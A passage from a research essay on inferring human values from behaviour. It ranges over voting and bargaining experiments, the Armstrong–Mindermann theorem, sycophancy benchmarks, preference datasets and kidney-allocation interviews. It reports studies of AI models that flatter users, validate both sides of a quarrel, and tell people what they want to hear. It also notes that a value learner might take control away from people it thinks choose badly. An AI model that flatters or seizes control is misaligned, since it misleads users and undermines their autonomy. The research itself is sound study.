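The evidence from outside the laboratory comes from a much larger sample. American ballots are secret, but whether someone voted is public record. In *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008) randomly assigned 180,002 households to receive one of four mailings or nothing before Michigan's August 2006 primary. Each mailing went to about 20,000 households, and all four urged people to do their civic duty.

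| Mailing | Turnout |
|---|---|
| None | 29.7% |
| Civic duty only | 31.5% |
| Notice that researchers would check who voted | 32.2% |
| The household's own voting record, with an update to follow | 34.5% |
| The household's and the neighbours' voting records, with an update to follow | 37.8% |

A mailing that simply reminded people to vote raised turnout by 1.8 percentage points, and one that said their neighbours would find out whether they voted raised it by 8.1. The second mailing also told people how many others on their street had voted, so some of its effect may come from learning what was normal there. Still, turnout rose with each increase in how exposed people's voting was to others.

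Gerber and colleagues wrote down a rule for voting that separates an inner sense of duty from the wish to be seen doing one's duty. In simplified form, a person votes if

pB + D + απ + γπD > C

Here p is the tiny chance of deciding the election, B is how much the result matters to the person, D is the satisfaction of doing one's duty, π is the chance that others will find out whether the person voted, α is how much that matters to the person, and C is the trouble of voting. The term with γ allows for being watched to either strengthen or weaken the sense of duty, as rewards sometimes weaken children's interest in a task.

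With past voting as the measure of duty, the underlying effect was about the same for frequent and occasional voters, so γ appears to be zero. This makes it easier to add reputation to a value model as a separate term. Past voting is an imperfect measure of duty, though, because some frequent voters may always have had neighbours who noticed whether they voted.

The experiment measures an average effect, but a value model often needs information about one person. If the mailing about neighbours discouraged nobody from voting, about one in five of the people who voted after receiving it did so because of it, but the voting records don't show which ones.

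The effect outlasted that election. *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, reports that households that received the mailing about neighbours were still more likely to vote that November and in two primaries in 2008, but that the effect had gone by the presidential election of November 2008. Some people may have formed a habit or come to see voting as a duty, while others may just have remembered the threat. Either way, worry about the neighbours can influence someone for two years, which makes it hard to separate social pressure from lasting values.

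### The offer someone could have made

Intentions, like audiences, make it hard for a learner to infer motives from choices. Falk and colleagues, and later Güney and Newell, found that how often people refuse a split giving them 2 and the proposer 8 depends on what else the proposer could have offered. When the alternative was an even split, 60% of Güney and Newell's responders refused. A learner that fits Fehr and Schmidt's formula to this case alone would infer that 60% of people dislike getting less than the other person enough to refuse 2 out of 10. It would then predict 60% refusals when the proposer has no choice, more than four times the actual 14%.

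Rabin explains this as responders reacting to what the proposer meant by the offer. Fehr and Schmidt's survey also describes theories in which responders react to the proposer's character, treating generous people generously and selfish people selfishly. Passing up an even split is evidence of both a mean intention and a mean character, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. An experiment in which responders get a mean offer from someone they know to be generous would help.

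### Many sets of values fit the same behaviour

We would not know what a person values even if we ran all these experiments and enough others to know what they would do in front of any audience, in any mood and with any alternatives.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function R, which scores what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any reward function, some planner produces exactly the observed behaviour. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces this behaviour whatever the person wants.

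The table below gives five possible explanations for why the player steals in private but splits on television. The last column shows what an assistant should do if it plays one game on the player's behalf and can choose whether to play in public.

| What the player values | How the player chooses | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Money, equality and being seen to split | Well | Play in public and split |
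| Money and equality, with 0.4 on being ahead | Well in private, but an audience makes splitting seem worth 20 more | Steal, in public or private |
| Money and equality, with 0.8 on being ahead | Well in public, but privacy makes stealing seem worth 20 more | Split, in public or private |
| Nothing | Acts this way regardless | Anything |
| The exact opposite of the first row | Always picks the worst option | Play in private and split |

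The first three rows also have the same margins, with stealing ahead by 15 in private and splitting ahead by 5 in public. They therefore predict the same rate of mistakes if the player sometimes picks the worse option at random, as the Boltzmann rule assumes.

Engineers who want only to predict choices can ignore this, because all five rows give the same predictions. It matters when an AI system acts on its estimate of what the player values. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show how large the system's regret could be, where regret is how far a course of action falls short of the best one. If we assume nothing about how people plan, then for any course the system takes, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function.

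### Why simplicity doesn't help

The last two rows of the table look too contrived to take seriously. Scientists often avoid contrived theories by preferring the simplest one that fits the data, a rule called Occam's razor.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out both the planner and the reward function. We can compute the behaviour from any pair that fits it, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The absurd pairs come very close to this limit. "The player wants nothing and acts this way regardless" needs only a program for the behaviour and one more line that sets all rewards to zero. "The player gets a point for doing whatever they do" is almost as short. Reversing both the planner and the reward function takes hardly any extra code, so the fifth row is about as simple as the first.

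A sensible explanation of someone's choices seems to require identifying which influences are biases and how strong each one is. For example, people will pay more for goods after thinking about an irrelevant high number, such as the last digits of their social security number. This effect appears to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of someone's biases would have to include that difference.

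Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this last step but can't prove it, because nobody has a precise definition of a sensible explanation. They prove the result about absurd pairs for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The result about reversal is enough to show that simplicity fails, since a rule that can't distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite can't reliably identify their values. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve this problem, and neither does choosing the simplest reward function, which is zero everywhere.

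A learner needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people value or how they go wrong that observation alone can't supply. People judge one another's motives all the time and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann think people must share such assumptions.

The result leaves open the possibility that machines can learn values. Existing methods already contain normative assumptions, such as that people choose well apart from random error, and these methods work on many well-defined problems. But their users should not mistake those assumptions for findings from the data.

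The result matters more if an AI system can influence the behaviour it learns from. Suppose a shopping assistant starts showing people's purchases to their neighbours, and the shoppers switch to more expensive brands. The assistant could conclude that the shoppers like those brands, or that it has pushed them into buying things they don't want. A system that is sure of someone's values could still do harm. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if it thinks the person chooses badly, it can serve those values best by taking control away from the person.

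### Looking for weaker assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that a few mild assumptions and plenty of data would be enough to infer people's motives from their choices. They described one attempt, then under review for a 2019 conference, as a promising start. It begins with a model of a person who chooses well apart from random error, then adjusts the model to fit the person's systematic mistakes. This works only if real people are fairly close to the initial model. A related approach trains the model of planning on cases where someone already knows what the person wants, so the problem becomes finding such cases.

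Another hope is that human values are simpler than they look. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, an internet forum post, suggests that evolution controls motivation through a few channels, like the innate signals in Byrnes's theory. The post uses a standard formula to estimate how many examples of expert behaviour a learner needs. Learning behaviour that depends on 1,000 features could take 20 billion examples, about 200 times as many as behaviour that depends on ten.

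One commenter objected that simple innate rewards can still produce complicated values, because what a brain learns also depends on a lifetime of experience. Another difficulty is that the formula gives the number of examples a learner needs when an expert is already pursuing the right goal, but Armstrong and Mindermann's learner has no shortage of examples, because it is given everything the person would ever do. Fewer channels would make behaviour easier to model, but they wouldn't show which channels carry values and which carry biases.

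### Ways to separate the motives

Despite the theorem, experiments can separate motives that are mixed together in a single choice, although each method relies on its own assumptions.

Changing the audience shows whether it affects a choice, and adding payments shows how much. In the Split or Steal example, the player would need a bonus of 15 to split in private and a bonus of 5 to steal on television, so being seen to split is worth 20 to the player. This assumes that the player treats the bonus as ordinary money and ignores it when making comparisons with the opponent. It also assumes that no audience influences the private choice. If Byrnes is right that people imagine the reactions of those they admire, some of that influence remains even when nobody is watching.

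Changing the alternatives can reveal motives that the original options conceal. Dana and colleagues describe a 1973 experiment in which a Black caller told white Americans that he had used his last dime to dial a wrong number, and asked them to call a tow truck for him. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help if they heard the request, but also more likely to hang up before he could make it. Someone who recorded only the answers to the request would overestimate how much liberals wanted to help. This method works only if a new alternative changes one thing at a time, which is hard to arrange. In an ultimatum game, for example, giving the proposer the option of an even split also gives the responder something to regret missing.

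Researchers can learn how much a feeling contributes to a choice by changing people's mood, as Grimm and Mengel did with a ten-minute delay. This method assumes that the delay affects only the feeling, and not, for example, how carefully people think.

Asking people for their reasons can correct a natural but mistaken reading of their choices. Some students who kept all 10 dollars in the dictator game told Dana and colleagues afterwards that they thought this was what people ought to do, and what others expected. Their choices alone made them look indifferent to the other person's expectations. But people may also adjust their reasons to suit the listener. As Gerber and colleagues note, survey respondents exaggerate how often they vote, and someone who votes for fear of the neighbours' disapproval may well tell an interviewer that it was out of duty. Reasons can also change under questioning.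 In a study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, some participants changed their minds about which of two answers was rational after the researchers argued for one of them.

Recording emotional reactions gives evidence that doesn't depend on what people say. Fehr and Schmidt describe a brain-imaging study in which people could punish another player. Those with more activity in the dorsal striatum, a region involved in reward, punished more. They may have punished because they expected to enjoy it, or enjoyed it because they had punished so heavily. To separate these explanations, the researchers compared people who all gave the maximum punishment when it was free, so differences in punishment could not explain differences in brain activity. Those with the most activity then paid the most to punish when it cost them money, which suggests that expected satisfaction drove the punishment.

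This is good evidence about what motivates people, but it depends on activity in the region meaning the same thing across people and situations. Recordings also miss feelings that people act to avoid, such as the guilt of the traveller in the taxi.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a game of poker to show what looking inside a mind could add. Alice has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been betting confidently. She stays in. She may want his money and be judging her chances by the cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. Her choice fits both motives, although they are opposites. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she calculated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we would first have to be sure that the part labelled "cards" represented cards, and a human brain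 has no labels at all.

### What this means for the five views

The difficulty of inferring motives from choices matters least to those who treat emotion and reputation as additional terms in a model of what people want. They can use experiments to find out which terms they need and how large to make them. But treating every steady influence as a want is a normative assumption (the first row of the table). It describes someone who enjoys being seen as fair reasonably well, but it poorly describes the waitress who nearly choked to death to avoid a scene.

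The distortion view faces more difficulty. An experiment can show that being watched by neighbours makes people vote, but not that voting was a mistake. A modeller has to either assume beforehand that a choice is a mistake, as Evans and colleagues did with impatience, or keep to cases where other evidence shows that someone misunderstood their options, as Bernheim and Rangel propose.

Byrnes's approach comes closest to looking inside Alice's program. If neuroscientists found the circuit behind Approval Reward, they might be able to tell whether a donor was moved by a stranger's need or by the thought of being admired. That would help predict what the donor will do when nobody can find out. But it would not show that the wish for admiration is any less part of the donor's values, since according to Byrnes many sincere values began the same way.

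People who start from norms and reasons can argue that the theorem supports them. If every value model needs assumptions about what counts as a value, it seems better to debate them openly than to leave them implicit in a choice rule. A norm can also remove the need to know someone's motive. If there is an accepted way to divide a shared bill, an assistant can divide it without finding out whether its user is generous or afraid of looking mean. But this only helps where people accept the same norm, and the motive matters again if the user wants to pay more than their share.

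Language models may be the most practical source of the missing assumptions. Human writing is full of judgements such as "she only gave because her boss was there", which contain the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann think people use. A model will also learn people's mistakes about motives, but researchers can find some of these through experiments. For example, engineers could describe the dictator game to a model, ask how many of the students who planned to give would take 9 dollars to leave the game unseen, and compare its answer with the actual result, 17 out of 43.

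## What human feedback records about feelings and face

When someone picks the better of two AI answers, their motives are as hard to infer as those behind a gift or a vote. Suppose a man asks an AI system whether he was wrong to skip his sister's wedding over an old quarrel. One answer defends his decision, and another advises him to apologise. If he picks the one that defends him, he may think it is better advice, or he may just be relieved. A reward model trained on his choice will favour such answers either way.

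### How an answer protects someone's face

Advice to apologise threatens what the sociologist Erving Goffman (1955) called face, the favourable self-image a person tries to keep up with others. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives two everyday examples. Acknowledging a friend's integrity in a difficult situation preserves the friend's face as a person of good character, while pointing out mistakes in someone's explanation threatens their face as a reliable source of information.

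Linguists later divided face into positive face, the wish for approval, and negative face, the wish to be free from interference. Praising a friend's plan supports their positive face, and saying "you might want to think about it" instead of "don't do it" protects their negative face.

Computer scientists call an AI system's excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. Most older tests had a user state a false belief, such as that Nice is the capital of France, and checked whether the model went along with it. That doesn't work for the wedding, because there is no agreed answer to check against. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, the finished version of the same study, instead measure how often a model protects the user's face. Their benchmark covers four behaviours:

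- Validation means reassuring the user or endorsing their feelings, for example with "You're right to feel this way".
- Indirectness means hedging or making vague suggestions instead of giving clear guidance.
- Accepting the framing means leaving the user's assumptions alone. Someone who was nearly hit by a car while longboarding asks how to become more fearless, and the model offers tips without mentioning that some fear is useful.
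- Moral sycophancy means siding with whoever asks.

For validation, indirectness and framing, GPT-4o labels each reply as showing the behaviour or not. The model's score is then

score = share of model replies showing the behaviour − share of human replies showing it

A score of zero means the model shows the measured behavior as often as people do. On 3,027 requests for personal advice, the 11 models tested scored far above zero.

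| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | 72% | 22% |
| Indirectness | 84% | 21% |
| Accepting the user's framing | 88% | 60% |

The gaps were similar on 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Readers had judged all 2,000 writers to be at fault.

The human replies came from strangers on an online forum, though, who can be blunt because they have little to lose by offending someone. A friend of the man who skipped the wedding would probably reassure him more than 22% of the time, so part of the gap in validation may reflect that bluntness.

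The test for moral sycophancy avoids this problem by comparing each model with itself. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had cleared, had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's side, and asked each model for a verdict on both versions. On average, the models cleared both people in 48% of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so in 15%, GPT-5 in 22% and the worst model in 68%. All of these models are now more than a year old. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a short course project from early 2026, Wang reports less of this behaviour in DeepSeek R1, which was trained to reason before it answers.

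A model that tells both sides of a quarrel that they did nothing wrong isn't applying a consistent standard. But one-sided accounts can also mislead an honest person, who might sympathise with a sister after hearing only her story and with her brother after hearing only his. In some cases, the model may side with both people because of how each told the story.

### Flattering advice and the wish to make up

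These rates don't measure whether people want models to behave this way. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied that question in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

In two of the experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from the Reddit forum, where readers had judged the writer to be at fault. They read a reply that either endorsed the writer's behaviour or disapproved of it. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants thought an AI or a person had written it. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI model for eight rounds. In half of these discussions, the model endorsed what the person had done.

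The table gives the estimated effect of endorsement compared with disapproval, in points on seven-point scales.

| Participants' answers | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far they felt in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
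| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Endorsement also raised people's trust in the model's competence and integrity by 6% to 9%. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

People therefore gave higher ratings to the advice that left them less willing to make up. If they care about the relationship, their ratings conflict with their values. They weren't necessarily rating their own comfort, since many described the endorsing models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They may have been trying to reward good advice, and thought the flattering reply was good partly because it was pleasant to read. In that case the rating expresses a value most people would stand by, the wish for honest advice, but rests on a mistaken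 belief about which reply was honest.

The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison because participants tended to read neutral replies as endorsement. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference came from endorsement making people stubborn and how much from disapproval making them sorry. In the live chats, nobody outside the conflict had judged who was at fault, so some people who ended up more convinced they were right may have been correct. Cheng and colleagues also measured what people intended to do, not whether they later did it.

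Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed source made a detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make up. People were responding to the verdict on whether they had done anything wrong. The man who skipped the wedding could hear "that must have been a miserable day for you" and be no less likely to ring his sister, as long as the next sentence didn't tell him he had done nothing wrong.

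### What preferred answers have in common

If flattery raises ratings in an experiment, it should also appear in the preference data that engineers use to train reward models. Cheng and colleagues looked for it with the ELEPHANT measures. In replies to 1,445 requests for advice, drawn from three datasets, 38% of preferred answers were validating, compared with 33% of rejected answers, and 58% were indirect, compared with 54%. They also examined a random sample of 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic released for training helpful and harmless assistants. There, 5% of preferred answers and 4% of rejected ones were validating, while 47% and 41% were indirect. Preferred answers were no more likely than rejected ones to accept the user's framing in either sample. The differences in validation and indirectness are statistically reliable but small.

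They also leave out whether the agreement was warranted. If someone correctly remembers that their train leaves at nine, a model that agrees isn't flattering them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study dated 14 October, accounted for this by having an AI grader judge whether each of the user's claims was valid, contested, unsupported or wrong. The grader also rated each answer from 0 (a strong challenge to the user) to 6 (explicit endorsement).

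The study covered three datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had made the request themselves. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public voted on answers to their own questions. Community Alignment contains judgements from people in five countries, collected to study how values differ. The table compares the preferred answer in each pair with the rejected one.

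| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment, so raters also cared about other things.

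The margins also depended on whether the user was right.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about a fact | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about a moral or personal matter | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Wrong, about a moral or personal matter | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters' preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This counts against the simple view that human feedback teaches models to flatter. The HH-RLHF and Community Alignment datasets support this conclusion well. When users were wrong about a moral or personal matter, raters in HH-RLHF only slightly preferred the more agreeable answer, and those in Community Alignment slightly preferred the more challenging one.

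The result is different in Chatbot Arena, where users who were wrong about a moral or personal matter show the largest margin in the table, 23.4 points. This is the case closest to the man and the wedding. These voters had asked the questions themselves, so their own face was at stake, while the crowdworkers were only pretending to have asked. We would expect this difference if feelings affect ratings mainly when the answer is about the rater. But the datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions, so we can't isolate the cause from this comparison.

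Users' preferences also depended on what they seemed to want. Chatbot Arena users who were wrong but showed they were open to disagreement slightly preferred the more challenging answer, by 3.5 points. For some people, a correction they have invited may not threaten face at all.

The labels behind these figures are noisy. When two AI graders judged which answer in a pair was more agreeable, or that neither was, their verdicts matched only 54% to 61% of the time. Random mistakes tend to shrink a margin, so the real preference for agreement may be somewhat stronger than the tables show. The direction of the preference is more certain, because the overall margin was positive in every dataset with all three graders that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried.

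A weak preference in the data can have a strong effect on a trained model, because a light penalty for drifting from the original language model magnifies small gaps in score. Suppose two answers differ only in agreeableness, the more agreeable one wins 59% of the time, and the original model gives both equally often. If the penalty has a weight of τ = 0.1, the trained model gives the agreeable answer about 38 times as often as the other. Real reward models score many qualities at once, so agreeableness will seldom determine which answer wins by itself, but it could still have a large influence on behaviour despite the small margins in the data.

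Models can also learn to flatter without any human rater preferring flattery. Many companies now use an AI judge in place of some human ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness, for which the judge was to reward answers that "validate their views". The researchers chose 20 values likely to cause this problem and trained a small model on each. Models trained towards these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained towards the opposites. In a separate test of 14 finished models, placing a short profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. A model's flattery is therefore weak evidence of what its human raters wanted.

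### Warm answers and cold ones

People often want both acknowledgement and honest advice, which creates a further problem for the ELEPHANT measures. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) argue in *FIGS* that the benchmark confuses warmth with flattery. They had a language model write two replies to each of 50 requests for advice, with the same sympathetic opening and reasoning. One reply reached the conclusion that the facts supported, and the other took the user's side. ELEPHANT's validation measure flagged all the honest replies and 96% of the flattering ones.

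In one request, a recruiter had told a candidate he was sure to get a job and then stopped answering the candidate's messages. A reply that called the situation awkward and then told the recruiter to admit the mistake counted as validating. That accurately describes the reply's tone, but the reply wasn't flattery.

The framing measure did better on these pairs, flagging 10% of the honest replies and 88% of the flattering ones. But when the researchers varied the style, it flagged between 70% and 96% of honest replies across five kinds, including cold ones and direct instructions, about as often as it flagged flattery. Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) also had trouble with this measure in *Sweet Talkers*, where they compared an AI judge's labels with their own on replies to questions about romantic relationships. For some phrasings of the questions, the judge labeled replies as accepting the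 user's framing 50 percentage points more often than the researchers did.

Pulipaka and colleagues then wrote 200 replies designed to do well on all three measures, with no sympathy and no hedging. One answered a person whose fiancée's father had just died, and who had found affectionate emails suggesting he'd had an affair. It was a list of orders that never mentioned the grief or the shock. ELEPHANT's validation measure flagged only 2.5% of these cold replies, but the FIGS judge marked 56.5% as failing to respond properly to what the person had shared.

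This criticism is only partly fair to ELEPHANT, which scores a model by its distance from people. If people validate 22% of the time and a model does so 2.5% of the time, the model's score is about −20 points. Cheng and colleagues treat scores close to zero as best, so the cold replies would look unusual rather than ideal. But an average can't show whether the warmth went to the right people. A model could match the human rate even if it comforted people who were in the wrong and scolded people in mourning. FIGS also didn't examine the test that asks for verdicts on both sides of a conflict, and that test doesn't depend on tone.

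Pulipaka and colleagues propose scoring flattery and warmth separately. In their benchmark, a simulated user pressures a model over ten turns. Eight recent models gave way to the user or flattered them in 26% to 64% of the conversations designed to test this, while seven of the eight almost always acknowledged what the user had shared. Telling the models to put accuracy first cut flattery by 24 to 57 percentage points but made all eight colder. Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate on the warmth tests rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. With instructions that asked for both honesty and warmth, four models flattered users about half as often or less and became no colder, which shows that a model can be warm without giving way. The researchers chose difficult scenarios and wrote those instructions with their own scoring rules in mind, so the figures are a poor guide to ordinary conversations.

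The pleasure people take in an answer can reflect what they value, so a value model shouldn't treat all of it as noise. Someone in mourning who prefers the kinder of two equally honest replies is expressing something they value. The same preference becomes a problem when it leads them to choose a dishonest reply over an honest one. A single score learned from their choices can't distinguish these cases unless the model also represents whether the reply's agreement with them was deserved.

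### Praise as a message

People use praise and blame to teach as well as to react, but so far we have treated a rating only as a reaction to an answer's quality or the feeling it produced. Older research on training robots and simulated animals shows how the intent to teach changes what a rating means.

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues asked people to train a virtual dog. They varied how well the dog had behaved earlier, then had it do the same thing in every condition. People judged it more favourably when it was an improvement than a decline. People's feedback therefore depended on what the learner usually did, which the researchers call its policy.

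MacGlashan and colleagues therefore proposed to read feedback as an estimate of a quantity called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is how well things will go if the learner takes action a in situation s and then acts as usual, and V(s) is how well they will go if it acts as usual from the start. Feedback is positive when the action is better than the learner's usual behavior in that situation.

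Suppose a trainee translator's work is usually worth 4 out of 10. She produces a translation worth 6, and her teacher's praise amounts to +2. A year later her usual standard is 8, and another translation worth 6 gets a −2. Treating these reactions as fixed scores gives an average of zero, but someone who knows her usual standard each time can recover the correct score of 6 from both, as 4 + 2 and 8 − 2.

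Comparisons avoid much of this difficulty. If the teacher compares two translations on the same day, one worth 6 and the other 5, her reactions are 6 − V and 5 − V, and the difference is 1 whatever V is. This is a good reason for engineers to prefer comparisons to star ratings or thumbs-up buttons. People who gave a thumbs-up to a passable answer from an early, weak model might not welcome the same answer from its successor.

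In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues asked people to teach a learner with rewards and punishments. They tested whether the teachers used rewards as incentives, which the learner would try to collect, or as signals about what to do, which the learner would try to interpret. People mostly used them as signals. Their rewards often failed as incentives, because a learner that only tried to collect as many as possible could earn more by going round in circles than by finishing the task. For instance, if a teacher takes away 1 point when a dog leaves a path and gives 2 when it returns, the dog gains a point every time it steps off and back on.

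A person would understand the 2 points as "yes, stay there", but an ordinary reward model does not represent what the teacher meant to communicate. Raters can send this kind of message even through a comparison. A rater who is tired of long answers may choose a short one that leaves out something useful, hoping to make later answers shorter, and the reward model may learn that the missing information was unwelcome.

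Feelings can produce the same pattern without any intention to teach. People are pleasantly surprised by an answer that is better than they expected and disappointed by one that is worse, as in the experiments on emotion prediction errors. A higher rating for an improvement could therefore reflect encouragement or delight. The experiment with the dog shows that feedback depends on the learner's past, but it doesn't separate these two explanations.

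### What the rating setting changes

People who rate AI answers for pay usually work alone, for a company they may never deal with again, and their friends and colleagues won't find out which answers they chose. This privacy should remove much of the audience effect that Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson measured, and leave a cleaner record of what the rater thinks. But it also removes some of what the model is supposed to learn. For example, a manager who rates draft emails in private may prefer the sharpest one, even though she would never send it under her own name.

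The setting can also make raters want to seem fair or well informed, because they know that someone will use their answers and may check them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the people who contributed to Community Alignment may have judged answers with values more explicitly in mind than Chatbot Arena's voters did. That could explain why the contributors didn't reward agreement with users who were wrong about moral or personal matters. The ratings would look the same whether the setting improved people's judgement or encouraged them to choose what a thoughtful person would be expected to choose.

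Raters often have no stake in the outcome either. A crowdworker who approves bad advice about a wedding won't face the consequences. But there is little evidence in the preference data that people with a real stake give more careful ratings. As the possible harm from wrongly agreeing with the user went from low to high, the margin in favour of agreeable answers fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points among the crowdworkers of HH-RLHF, but rose from 7.8 to 16.3 among the real users of Chatbot Arena. Caring about the outcome may make people want good advice more, but also make criticism harder to hear. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' view that raters judge which answer is better of its kind seems to fit the crowdworkers better than the users asking about their own problems.

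Mood is the least studied of these influences. In Grimm and Mengel's experiment, people were much more likely to accept low offers after a delay of about ten minutes. A rater who has just read an unwelcome correction may be in a similar state to someone who has just received an insulting offer. None of the studies of AI answers described here put raters in a good or bad mood before they compared answers, or had some of them work in front of an observer. The evidence that mood and being observed affect people's choices comes from other kinds of decision, so the size of these effects in preference data is unknown.

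To test whether relief explains such ratings, researchers could ask people to rate advice as soon as they read it and again a month later, when they know how the conflict turned out. If the man's sister has stopped taking his calls and he still prefers the answer that defended him, relief is no longer a good explanation for his rating. If he changes his mind, engineers will have to decide which rating to train on. The later one has an advantage, because by then he has seen more of what the advice led to.

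A friend who gave him the same advice might have to explain it to the sister at the next family party. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this accountability helps keep human advice balanced, because people who advise friends have to consider everyone affected and their own standing in the community. An AI model has no standing in the community, and a paid rater who approved its answer will never hear from the family.

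## Responsibility: judging it in others and bearing it oneself

A doctor who gives a scarce kidney to one patient may have to face the family of another who is still waiting. Some people would also want the doctor to consider whether either patient's conduct had damaged their kidneys. A value model that helps with such decisions therefore has to assess patients' responsibility roughly as people do. Whether the doctor can transfer responsibility for the result to the model is a separate question.

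About 100,000 people in the United States need a kidney transplant, and there are too few donors. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked people which patients should come first, fitted weights to their answers, and built the weights into an algorithm that matches donors with patients. They offered this as a proof of concept and did not recommend using their weights in a real exchange, which would need the views of patients, donors, surgeons and hospital staff. Later studies have examined whether such weights capture how people make these choices at all.

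### Twenty interviews about kidneys

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public, who imagined sitting on a hospital committee that writes the rules for allocating kidneys. The participants first said which facts about a patient should count, then thought aloud as they chose between two patients in each of three cases. The first case was tailored to each participant and set two things they cared about against each other. The other two were the same for everyone, and people had found them difficult in an earlier experiment.

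In the third case, one patient was underweight, had one dependent and would gain 10 years of life. The other had no dependents and would gain 20 years. Twelve participants chose the first patient. One of them thought that 10 years would be the difference between leaving a child and leaving a young adult, but added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision". Another felt that the pros and cons cancelled out, and decided by who had waited longer. A participant who chose the second patient found the case really difficult and decided by the years of life gained.

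Ten of the 20 used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Some asked only whether a patient had any dependents, because losing a parent seemed as terrible for one child as for two. Some ignored a difference of two years on the waiting list. Others thought waiting time mattered only once it reached about five years, because they had heard that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

Many value models in this field are linear, so they multiply each fact by a fixed weight and add up the results. Suppose a participant thinks having dependents is worth 6 points, however many there are. A linear model that adds 6 points per dependent scores a patient with one dependent correctly but gives 12 points to a patient with two. If it adds 3 points per dependent, it scores the patient with two correctly but gives only 3 points to the patient with one.

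During the interview, four participants changed their minds about whether a fact should count. One had said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant shouldn't matter, then began to use them as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some said that more information about the patients might change their decision.

Twenty people are too few to show how common any of this is, and the group was mostly female and leaned socially liberal. But the interviews show that people reason in ways a linear model can't represent.

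### Looking ahead and looking back

Participants considered a patient's drinking or smoking for two reasons. Some used it to predict whether the patient would look after a new kidney, which is forward-looking responsibility. Others thought that patients who had ignored warnings should be held accountable for it, which is backward-looking responsibility. Keswani and colleagues list seven participants who favoured patients likely to act responsibly in future, and nine who would give patients lower priority for past misconduct, such as drinking or serious crimes. Three participants appear on both lists.

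Imagine three patients who would each gain 20 years if a new kidney lasted. The first still drinks heavily, so the kidney has a 60% chance of lasting. The second drank heavily but has been sober for years, and the third never drank and has an inherited disease. The chance is 90% for both.

| Patient | Expected years gained | Did drinking cause the illness? |
|---|---|---|
| Still drinks | 12 | Yes |
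| Used to drink | 18 | Yes |
| Never drank | 18 | No |

Forward-looking responsibility fits expected utility because it affects the chances of a good outcome. Ranking the patients by expected utility puts the first last and the other two level. Someone who considers past conduct will prefer the third patient to the second, although a transplant would do both the same amount of good. Expected utility compares the possible futures after each choice, and the second patient's past drinking is the same in all of them.

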